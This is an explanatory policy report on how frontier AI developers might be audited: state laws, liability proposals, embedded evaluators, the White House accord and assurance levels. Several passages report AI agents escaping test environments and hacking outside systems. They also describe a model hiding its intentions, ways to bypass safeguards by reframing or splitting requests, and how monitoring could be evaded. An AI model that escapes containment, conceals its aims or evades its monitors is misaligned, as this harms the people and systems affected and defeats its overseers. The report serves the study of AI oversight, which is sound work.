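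A developer that fails to get an audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) gives the same amounts, and the same 2028 start for audits, for the law as signed. The maximum first penalty is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company required to get an audit, so developers may worry more about public embarrassment over a bad report.

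SB 315 gives developers no protection from lawsuits in return. It leaves all existing rights and remedies in place, so the hospital patient could bring the same negligence claim as before. She could not sue for a violation of the Act, but a published report that the developer broke its promises could help her prove carelessness. But the audit might not cover the danger that injured her. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It covers cyberattacks only if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. An attack that a customer directs against one hospital probably falls outside that definition.

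### Regulatory markets

Under SB 315, the developer writes most of the criteria for its own audit. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who studies AI regulation, and Jack Clark of Anthropic had already proposed a "regulatory market", in which government sets the goals and companies must pay private firms to hold them to those goals.

The government first decides what outcomes it wants. It then licenses private regulators, which have to show that their methods can deliver those outcomes. Each AI company must buy oversight from one of them but can choose which. The private regulators compete for business by finding cheaper or more effective methods, while the government monitors their results and can withdraw their licenses.

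In a hypothetical example, a government might cap people's annual fraud losses from misuse of a model at $1 million per million users. One private regulator might require its clients to check customers' identities, and another might monitor accounts for suspicious activity. If losses among one regulator's clients exceeded the cap, the government could suspend that regulator's license without knowing which method works better.

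Ball drew on this proposal and kept the competing licensed bodies, but dropped the obligation to use one and the government's power to set the goals. Fathom restored that power but left participation voluntary. Private auditing can therefore be compulsory, and a compulsory scheme does not need to reward companies for joining. Losing an auditor is also more serious under a compulsory scheme. Under Ball's plan, a developer whose certifier loses its license can keep operating without legal protection, but a company in a regulatory market would need another licensed regulator to operate legally.

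Companies still pick their regulators, so they may look for a lenient one, as under Ball's scheme. Government cannot judge regulators on catastrophes that have not happened yet, so it has to use a substitute measure, such as a model's score on a test of whether it can help make a biological weapon. Once officials specify the test and the passing score, they are doing much of the technical work that the market was supposed to do.

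### California's plan for state standards

California's SB 1047 would have required annual audits from January 2026, according to LegiPlex, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. On September 18, 2026, nine days after signing the two laws on auditors, he issued an order that revived parts of the bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told the state's Government Operations Agency to advise by November 16 on whether several changes to the law would be feasible and effective, but it did not itself require any audits. One change would make all large frontier developers host IVOs in their labs for periodic audits and evaluations. Another would require independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must already file.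 IVOs would also continually check that a "kill switch" for each frontier model works. The order also told the agency to publish, by May 1, 2027, the criteria for becoming an IVO.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated November 16, and Newsom's office released it two days later. The agency wrote it in consultation with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, including Hadfield. Her influence seems clear in the division of work. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would set binding standards for safety, security and transparency, and licensed IVOs would turn them into testing procedures. The executive order had asked about a weaker arrangement, in which an IVO would decide whether the standards for checking developers' filings were adequate.

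The IVOs would assess developers continually. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that testing and verification would run through training, development and deployment. A yearly audit in Illinois, by contrast, could take place months after a dangerous training run. The 2026 attacks by AI agents happened during testing, so an evaluator already working in the company would have had a better chance of noticing the danger in time.

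Regulators would also receive the IVOs' findings without redactions, UA.News reports. A developer could no longer keep a serious weakness from the state by calling it a trade secret. Developers would also face a far greater threat than Illinois's fines. Wiblin says a company would have to prove its compliance, and that if it could not, a court could stop it from developing models further until it did.

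Accounts of the report differ on who would have to comply. The governor's summary says the standards would bind all AI companies, while UA.News and Wiblin describe duties on large frontier developers. The narrower version seems more likely, because the report deals only with catastrophic risk. It leaves out discrimination, job losses and threats to children, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report's co-authors argue that a system of qualified auditors for catastrophic risk would make it easier to check for other harms later.

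The report is not law, and California's legislators could not introduce bills based on it until they returned on December 7. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Wiblin notes that a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, the same month as Illinois's audit duty. Legislators could make it effective immediately, but only with a two-thirds majority in both houses. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended. Developers might challenge any of these laws in court, for instance by arguing that California was regulating conduct outside its borders.

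Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits, but none had passed by late November 2026, as Tam notes in *United States*. Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer comply with a federal law instead if the state's emergency management agency formally recognizes that law and its requirements, including audits, are equivalent or stricter. Until then, developers may have to meet several states' requirements at once.

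### Child-safety audits and the European middle form

California's SB 1119 provides for audits of child safety, one of the harms that the November report leaves out. The argument from harm to outsiders applies less well here, because the injured child is often the user. But children rarely choose a chatbot for its safety record, and their parents cannot see how the company tests it. A company that refused an audit might therefore lose few customers, so a voluntary scheme could fail here too.

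The European Union combines a binding duty with an optional way of meeting it. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Illinois's threshold. The Act does not require developers to use an outside evaluator.

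Developers that sign a code of practice published in July 2025, however, commit to having qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through it, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that declines, as Meta did in 2025, must still obey the Act and show regulators by other means that it does.

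A developer that signs the European code gets a simpler way to prove compliance, but no protection from liability to people its models injure. The hospital patient therefore gives up much less under the European offer than under Ball's. The code also calls only for evaluations of models, which are narrower than full audits. And since developers can meet the duty in other ways, the code does not guarantee that outsiders will evaluate any particular developer's models.

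### Do mandates freeze immature methods?

Auditors are still working out how to test frontier models, and a legal duty could lock in their current methods. In his veto message on SB 1047, quoted in the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, Newsom wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". Ball objects to imposing technical standards now for a similar reason. If a 2024 law had told auditors to check whether a chatbot answers dangerous questions, developers would have prepared for that test and might have passed it easily in 2026 while their agents were breaking into other companies' systems.

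The danger depends on which details are written into the law. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" rather than a particular test, and requires developers to review their frameworks every year. From 2029, the state's emergency management agency must also publish an annual report with any changes it recommends to the Act. The numerical thresholds are harder to change because only the legislature can do so. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models will not be audited.

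A law that avoids locking in specific methods can end up requiring very little. Frontier AI has few generally accepted auditing standards, so auditors have a lot of freedom to decide how much work is enough. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

The objection applies more strongly to California's plan because the state would write the standards. Licensed IVOs could still change their tests as models changed if the standards specified results and not methods. European regulators and developers can also revise the code of practice without amending the AI Act. Under either arrangement, officials have to notice when a standard is out of date, and evaluators may keep using a familiar test because regulators have already accepted it.

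More testing could also create risks. The governor's office says AI models escaped from testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems in dozens of recent incidents. A law that requires tests at every stage creates more opportunities for such incidents unless it also requires secure places to run the tests. The November report's proposal for verified containment measures could help, but evaluators would need to have the measures working before the extra testing began.

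Waiting for better methods is also risky, and auditors will learn slowly without access to frontier companies. OpenAI's agreements show that they can do some of that learning without a mandate. But the evidence that changed Newsom's position was about danger. In his September order, he cites AI agents that hacked other companies and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, but no advance in auditing since his veto. The case for acting now therefore supports a general duty to let auditors in more strongly than it supports detailed rules on how they should test.

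## Two other views: rely on liability, or keep audits voluntary and unrewarded

Two other groups would let developers decide whether to hire an auditor, but would not reward audits with protection from lawsuits, so the hospital patient could still sue. The first group wants developers to pay in full for the harm they cause, and expects them to seek audits to limit those payments. The second would leave audits to contracts and reputation.

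### Paying in full for harm

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specializes in AI governance, proposes making frontier developers strictly liable. In *Your AI Breaks It?* he compares them to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger. Courts treat such activities as abnormally dangerous because they are uncommon and create large risks even when people are careful. The hospital patient would no longer have to prove carelessness, but she could still lose if she couldn't prove causation.

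A developer that has to pay for all the harm its models do has a reason to buy any audit whose benefit to society exceeds its cost. If the developer in the earlier example owed compensation to the outsiders its models harmed, buying the $10 million audit it refused would leave it $24 million better off. No official would have to decide what the auditor checks. The developer would also have no reason to choose a lenient auditor, because a certificate would not reduce what it owed.

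Negligence law gives a weaker incentive than strict liability, because the plaintiff has to point to a precaution that the developer should have taken. Sometimes only the developer knows about the danger, and sometimes the right precaution is not to release the model, which is hard to argue in court. A strictly liable developer pays either way, so it has a reason to look for risks that no plaintiff's lawyer would find. Strict liability also weakens Ball's argument that liability discourages disclosure, because a developer gains much less from saying it didn't know about a danger if it has to pay anyway.

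### Punitive damages for near misses

The incentive fails when the harm would be so large that a court could not in practice make the developer pay compensation. In an essay for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil calls these dangers uninsurable risks. He proposes that courts add punitive damages to compensation in "near miss" cases, where a model does harm that the developer can pay for but that is related to a much larger danger.

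Suppose an AI agent escapes from its test environment and shuts down a hospital's computers for a day, causing $20 million of damage. The same failure in a more capable agent might have caused a catastrophe. Let q be the yearly chance of the catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, and p the yearly chance of a near miss like the hospital shutdown. In a simplified version of Weil's scheme, the court sets punitive damages, D, so that the developer's expected payments equal the expected loss from the catastrophe:

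pD = qL, so D = qL/p

If q is 1 in 100,000 and L is $1 trillion, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If p is 1 in 50, D is $500 million. The developer then has to take the catastrophe into account years before it happens, while the company can still be sued.

These numbers are invented, and a real court would struggle to find better ones. In a commentary on the LawAI site, a defender of the proposal concedes that estimating the size of a catastrophe that never happened is a "formidable epistemic challenge". The award is proportional to q, so if one expert witness puts the chance ten times higher than another, the damages are ten times higher too.

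Developers might also prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. For instance, a company could program its agents never to touch hospital computers without fixing whatever made them escape. Weil accepts that this is a real problem in the discussion under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He would give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are correlated. The developer would pay a lot if making the near miss rarer would also make the catastrophe rarer, and little if the two are barely connected. This seems like the right adjustment, but the court would have to estimate a second number that is at least as uncertain as the first.

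Weil's proposal also faces legal obstacles. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil wants them available for ordinary negligence and under strict liability. The LawAI commentary argues that state courts, state legislatures or Congress could make this change. The US Constitution may be a harder obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the hospital example is 25 times the compensation. The Court has also let juries consider the harm that a defendant's conduct was likely to cause, which helps Weil's case, but it has never approved punitive damages for a danger as speculative as this one.

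Some of the plan would need legislation. In the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund and requiring companies that train or deploy advanced systems to carry liability insurance. He also wants lawmakers to announce the new rules before the first case arises, since developers can't respond to a penalty they don't expect.

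### Would insurers demand audits?

Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, a summary of one of his talks. An insurer that has to pay for a developer's accidents would want to know how likely they are. The insurer could refuse to cover a developer that had not passed an audit, as Ball suggested in February 2026, or charge that developer more.

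An insurer is in some ways a better customer for an audit than the developer, because the developer may want a clean report, while the insurer loses money if the report is wrong. The insurer can also compare the claims records of companies that used different auditors and stop accepting audits from those whose clients have the most accidents.

However, an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. If a policy pays at most $500 million, a $1 trillion catastrophe costs the insurer no more than a $500 million accident. The insurer would therefore care most about frequent, moderately expensive failures, and its auditors would probably concentrate on those. Insurers also base prices on past losses, and frontier AI has caused few so far.

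Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. Meanwhile, a few specialists have started selling cover for AI that is tied to an assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, audits AI agents against its own standard and insures those that pass. Armilla, which works with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, assesses a system before covering losses if it performs worse than expected. Insurers therefore sometimes demand audits, but mainly of products that businesses sell or use, and these policies fall far short of covering a frontier developer against a catastrophe.

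If a law required insurance that no insurer would sell, no company could legally train the models the law covered. Some supporters of strict liability might welcome that result, but insurance companies would then decide whether those models could be trained, and they may know less about AI than the regulators Ball distrusts.

### Where liability runs out

Courts mostly act after somebody has been hurt. Weil's plan avoids this problem only if smaller accidents come first, and he admits in the LawAI essay that some uninsurable risks may come without such warnings. For example, a model that hides its intentions until it can do great damage would give no one a reason to sue beforehand. Weil also says that liability deals badly with races between companies. A developer that releases a much better model may push its rivals to take less care over safety, but no court could sensibly make that developer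 pay for its rivals' accidents.

He answers that other policies should fill these gaps, with liability as the main support. Liability and mandatory audits can work together, since Illinois's SB 315 requires audits and leaves people's right to sue intact. Full liability would also cover smaller harms that SB 315's auditors can ignore, such as an attack on a single hospital. But supporters of mandatory audits worry most about harms that come without warnings, and for those harms liability gives developers little reason to hire an auditor. Liability therefore works better as an addition to an audit requirement than as a replacement.

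### Leaving audits to contract

The second group thinks it is too early for the law to give audits any particular role. Part of the argument comes from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, whose *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warns lawmakers against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify that companies follow them. However, the foundation broadly favored the 2025 version of SB 813, including its legal protection for certified developers.

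The Reason Foundation's example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the body that Google wants to copy for AI. It grew out of voluntary associations of stockbrokers that the federal government gradually empowered to make and enforce rules. In 2024, a federal appeals court objected when the authority expelled a brokerage without adequate government oversight. The think tank fears that California's private certifiers could also gradually gain power over companies that joined voluntarily.

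Another reason to wait is that the tests are weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University, says that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. A certificate based on such tests could reassure people without making them safer, and it would do more damage if it also blocked their lawsuits. Under a private contract, the developer and the auditor can change the method as soon as it stops working, and nobody outside the contract loses any rights.

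Contracts may also give auditors better access, since developers are likely to show more to evaluators they have chosen and can hold to a confidentiality agreement. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have been testing how much they will show such evaluators.

### The embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise that day (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). An evaluator who works inside a company can follow a model's training and question the people responsible, instead of testing a finished product for a few weeks.

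According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays for the work and that was already its business partner. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had also begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI followed on November 16 with its four agreements.

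The table compares the terms of three of these arrangements. The details come from Reuters' reporting in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research statements quoted by Mowshowitz, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
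| **Team** | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| **Access** | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, some unreleased, with training data and records of flagged behavior | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with selected tests and transcripts |
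| **Publication** | Anthropic cannot veto findings on risk but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

Anthropic did not offer METR's terms to every evaluator. Its evaluators fall into three tiers, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish anything. That tier includes SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published.

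OpenAI's arrangements fall further short of what its chief executive promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. An employee who thinks the company is hiding a problem would therefore struggle to get that into the report.

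Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI fired, had been its technical contact for two of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says the company is quietly abandoning Altman's promise. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed to aim for a broader assessment in early 2027.

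### What voluntary access has revealed

METR published two reports on Anthropic on November 5. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says this work began well before the September pledge and is separate from it, so the reports are evidence about voluntary access in general. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

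The other report shows that a voluntary audit can produce a public disagreement with the company that agreed to it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed an early warning threshold.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to verify, but argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger that METR is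 worried about. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the evidence from competitors, but a much weaker one for keeping it from a government office that could hold it securely. A voluntary scheme does not require that any such office receive the evidence. Transluce's complete findings on OpenAI, for example, will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and behavior and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also promised to work with an external auditor or evaluator and appoint an independent board committee to receive all the findings.

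The auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is close to a claims audit, because the company decides what its controls are intended to do. The accord does not set up a common auditor or specify how to test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

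*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding, but that it creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that ignored the accord would face no penalty under it. Regulators could perhaps sue the company for deception if it falsely told customers that an outsider had audited its models, but that would not help if it said nothing about audits.

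The companies have since agreed to some dates. After they met with officials on December 3, the White House said the companies would hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. Their board committees will also "aim" to meet by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If the companies keep to the first date, all six will have auditors a year before Illinois's audit duty begins. But an auditor hired to satisfy the accord could have a much narrower job than one working under SB 315, which specifies what the report must contain.

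The accord also leaves room to turn its steps into law later. A purely voluntary arrangement may therefore be temporary, as the Reason Foundation feared, and the companies that sign early will help write the standards.

### Does reputation do enough?

A developer can narrow a voluntary audit whenever it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI narrowed its promise from employee-like access to a set of limited pilots in about two months, while the industry was watching. Mowshowitz notes that the company now presents the pilots as part of its commitments under the accord and does not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

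Defenders of voluntary audits can answer that the shortfall is public because the evaluators were free to describe it. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm what an employee told Apollo. Mowshowitz also counts the agreements as good news, because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them and the evaluators are credible.

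But exposure only works if it hurts the company. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it currently has investors to reassure. OpenAI announced its agreements in the same week that California's attorney general sued it over what he called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, as ITPro reports. This makes it hard to separate the effect of reputation from that of lawsuits and the threat of new laws.

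## Should auditors check a developer's own claims or a public standard?

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, but the auditors mostly check whether each developer has kept its own promises. Under Ball's voluntary 2025 scheme, auditors would have applied standards that the developer didn't write. Whether audits are mandatory is therefore a separate question from what auditors should check.

A claims audit tests the developer's own statements. A standards audit tests the developer against a public standard, and it can take two forms. In a rules audit, the auditor checks whether the developer followed detailed instructions, such as running a prescribed set of tests. In an outcome audit, the government names a result, and the auditor works out how to tell whether the developer has achieved it.

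### One safeguard, audited three ways

Suppose a developer states in its safety framework that its safeguards block requests for help with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The customer in the earlier example could have used ransomware to shut down the hospital. Either type of audit could cover this safeguard, but the hospital would learn different things from each.

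| | Who decides what counts as a pass | A possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| **Claims audit** | The developer, through what it chose to say | The safeguards blocked ransomware requests, as the developer stated |
| **Rules audit** | The government, in detail | The model refused 99.4% of the required test requests, and the rule demands 99% |
| **Outcome audit** | The government sets the goal, and the auditor decides how to measure it | Unskilled people did no better at a simulated attack with the model than without it |

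In a claims audit, the auditor first has to settle what the developer's claim means. If a developer says its model blocks requests to write ransomware, "blocks" could mean every request or most of them, and the claim might cover only the public chatbot or also the version that businesses build into their own software. The auditor then needs the developer's test records, including unpublished results, and proof that the tested version is the one customers use. It also helps to test the model with its safeguards switched off, because if the model can't write ransomware anyway, even useless safeguards will look effective.

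The auditor would also try to get past the safeguards, but even if every attempt failed, an attacker who tried more often might succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − s)ⁿ. If s were 0.3%, 1,000 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, so an auditor who made 1,000 failed attempts can't confidently rule out a success rate that high. At that rate, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would get through about 30 times. The calculation also assumes that the auditor's attempts resemble the attacker's, which nobody can guarantee.

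A pass means that, as far as the auditor could tell, the developer's claim was true of that system at that time, but not that the developer has done enough. The model might still help an attacker find weak points in a hospital's network or steal a nurse's password, if the developer made no claims about those risks.

For a rules audit, a regulator might require the developer to test each new model on 2,000 prescribed ransomware requests, of which it must refuse at least 99%. The auditor needs the results, enough access to repeat some of the tests, and evidence that the developer did not train the model on the test itself. Two competent auditors should reach the same finding, and a hospital choosing between two models could compare their scores. But a pass reveals little about how the model handles other requests. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety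 evaluations* that Anthropic argued, in a paper of November 13, 2026, that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations. A model may refuse a blunt request but give the same help after the user reframes it several times.

For an outcome audit, the government might require that a model not make an unskilled person materially more likely to succeed at a ransomware attack. An auditor could test this by asking two groups of volunteers to attack a simulated hospital network and giving only one group the model. The model's contribution is the difference between the two groups' success rates. Suppose each group has 40 people, and four succeed with the model and two without it. The measured difference is five percentage points, but with groups this small the true difference could plausibly be zero or more than 15 points.

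The hospital would most like to have this finding, but it is also the hardest to trust. The auditor has to decide how skilled the volunteers should be, how long they get and what "materially" means. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and that experts have reached little agreement on the main risks and how they might arise.

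### Why Brundage and colleagues combine the tasks

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors both verify a developer's claims and evaluate its practices against outside standards. The combination comes partly from financial auditing, where auditors check particular figures and also examine the controls that produced them. Checking only claims would leave out any danger the developer never mentions, while an auditor who used only standards might overlook a false statement on a subject they don't cover.

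The paper applies both tasks to four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models or data, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. For each, the auditor would compare the company with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. Brundage and colleagues concede that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist yet, so experts would have to fill the gaps. They also want auditors to choose the measures of success, because a company could choose the ones it does well on.

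Their case for auditing whole organizations rests on what they call abstraction errors. An auditor makes one by reaching a correct finding about part of a company and treating it as a finding about the whole. The ransomware safeguard could mislead an auditor in four ways:

- The public chatbot passes, but the company has given a business partner an early version with fewer safeguards.
- A week after the audit, the company loosens a filter or lets the model run code on its own.
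- The model refuses to write ransomware in a single chat, but a user splits the job into harmless-looking steps and has an AI agent put the pieces together.
- Thieves copy the model from a poorly guarded server and run it without any of the safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues say that at least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen. They therefore want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Records of computing power can reveal a large training run that the company never mentioned, and interviews can show whether staff who raise concerns can delay a release.

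### The four AI Assurance Levels

The four levels reflect how thoroughly an auditor does any of this work, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system from outside, plus some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment, and differences between written policy and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
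| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months; partial access to the inner workings of key models, decision records and interviews | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked test results | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| **AAL-3, high** | Several years; full access to every model and the right to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring equipment or collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
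| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous; several independent teams, checks on the hardware and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to these cost estimates, but even the highest would be a small expense for any company that SB 315 requires to get an audit.

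In the ransomware case, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor would take most of what the company says on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests, check that the model being tested is the one customers use, and find out whether managers followed their own release procedure. At AAL-3, the auditor would watch training and deployment as they happen, and could tell customers when a change had made an earlier finding out of date. AAL-4 borrows from arms control verification, where each side assumes the other may cheat.

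In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described the second-highest level, AAL-3, as at least very difficult to carry out and the highest, AAL-4, as infeasible. They guessed that with heavy investment the methods might be ready in early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4. The main obstacle is that an auditor can rule out deception only by knowing that nothing is missing, and an employee could carry a model out of a data center on a USB stick. For now, they recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

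By these definitions, Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI is probably AAL-1. METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, because its staff see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see. No frontier developer has announced anything like AAL-3.

The assurance level is independent of what the auditor checks. An AAL-3 audit can establish almost beyond doubt that a developer kept its promises, even if it promised very little. If a government sets a demanding standard but pays for only an AAL-1 check, a developer might pass by hiding its worst results. A law that requires only that developers have an "independent audit" specifies neither the assurance level nor what the auditor must check.

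### The case for starting with claims

Claims audits can begin before anyone has agreed on standards, which is their main attraction. This is valuable because AI changes so fast that an early rule may entrench a bad policy, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe this dilemma in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They present California's SB 53, the 2025 disclosure law for frontier developers, as a way to gather the evidence in the meantime.

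SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Before releasing a model, they must also disclose their risk assessments and how much they involved outside evaluators, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The law lets companies design their own precautions, since they have much of the expertise, and Ziosi and colleagues say that it gives government bodies the power to verify what the companies report. Bommasani and colleagues had outlined this approach in their 2025 report for California, where they described it as "trust but verify".

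Verification is the weaker part of California's SB 53. A draft of the bill would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year to check compliance with their own safety protocols, with the results going to the attorney general. The legislature removed that requirement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill. Under the current law, a developer can simply state that it used no outside evaluators.

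*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without stronger third-party verification, officials may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. This seems likely. If a company reports that it tested its ransomware safeguards for two weeks but actually stopped after three days, an official has no easy way to find out. An auditor with the test records could find out in an afternoon, and a company that expects an auditor to look has a strong reason not to publish the false figure.

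Ziosi and colleagues treat SB 53 as unfinished. They want California to strengthen the organizations that assess AI, and they list the level of detail in safety frameworks among the choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years. One of the report's authors has since moved to Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on it, has moved to OpenAI. The law regulates both companies.

### Vague promises and honest bad news

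The level of detail matters because an auditor can't test a vague promise. *Show Your Work* (2026), a commentary on the Illinois law from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives an example from developers' existing frameworks: "we may also solicit external expert input". A company that consults no experts has still kept this promise.

Audits could even encourage developers to word their promises vaguely. When nobody checks, a specific promise earns a company some goodwill and does it little harm if the company falls short. Once an auditor will report every breach, and a state can fine the company for it, each specific promise becomes a risk. A careful lawyer would advise replacing "we will test for two weeks" with "we will conduct appropriate testing". The company might test as much as before, but outsiders would know less about its testing.

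The White House accord has a similar weakness. By the end of December 2026, its signatories are to announce how they will ensure that their models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to CNA. An auditor can apply that standard only by asking what the company expected. The companies have until the end of January to adopt minimum internal standards, but the deadline for hiring the auditors who might apply them is a month earlier.

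The NYU center thinks developers should publish concrete frameworks with internal processes that an auditor can check. It also suggests that Illinois's emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. Such guidance could help auditors decide how much to examine, but it could not make a company promise more.

A stronger remedy is to require developers to answer the most important question, how dangerous they think their models are, and have an outsider assess the answer. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for federal law, which the California Assembly committee quotes at length, would require developers to give independent evaluators an unredacted copy of their latest risk report and access to their most capable models. The evaluator would then publish a review of the report's rigor and of any redactions, and say whether it agrees with the company about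 the level of each major risk. Developers could still be vague about their methods.

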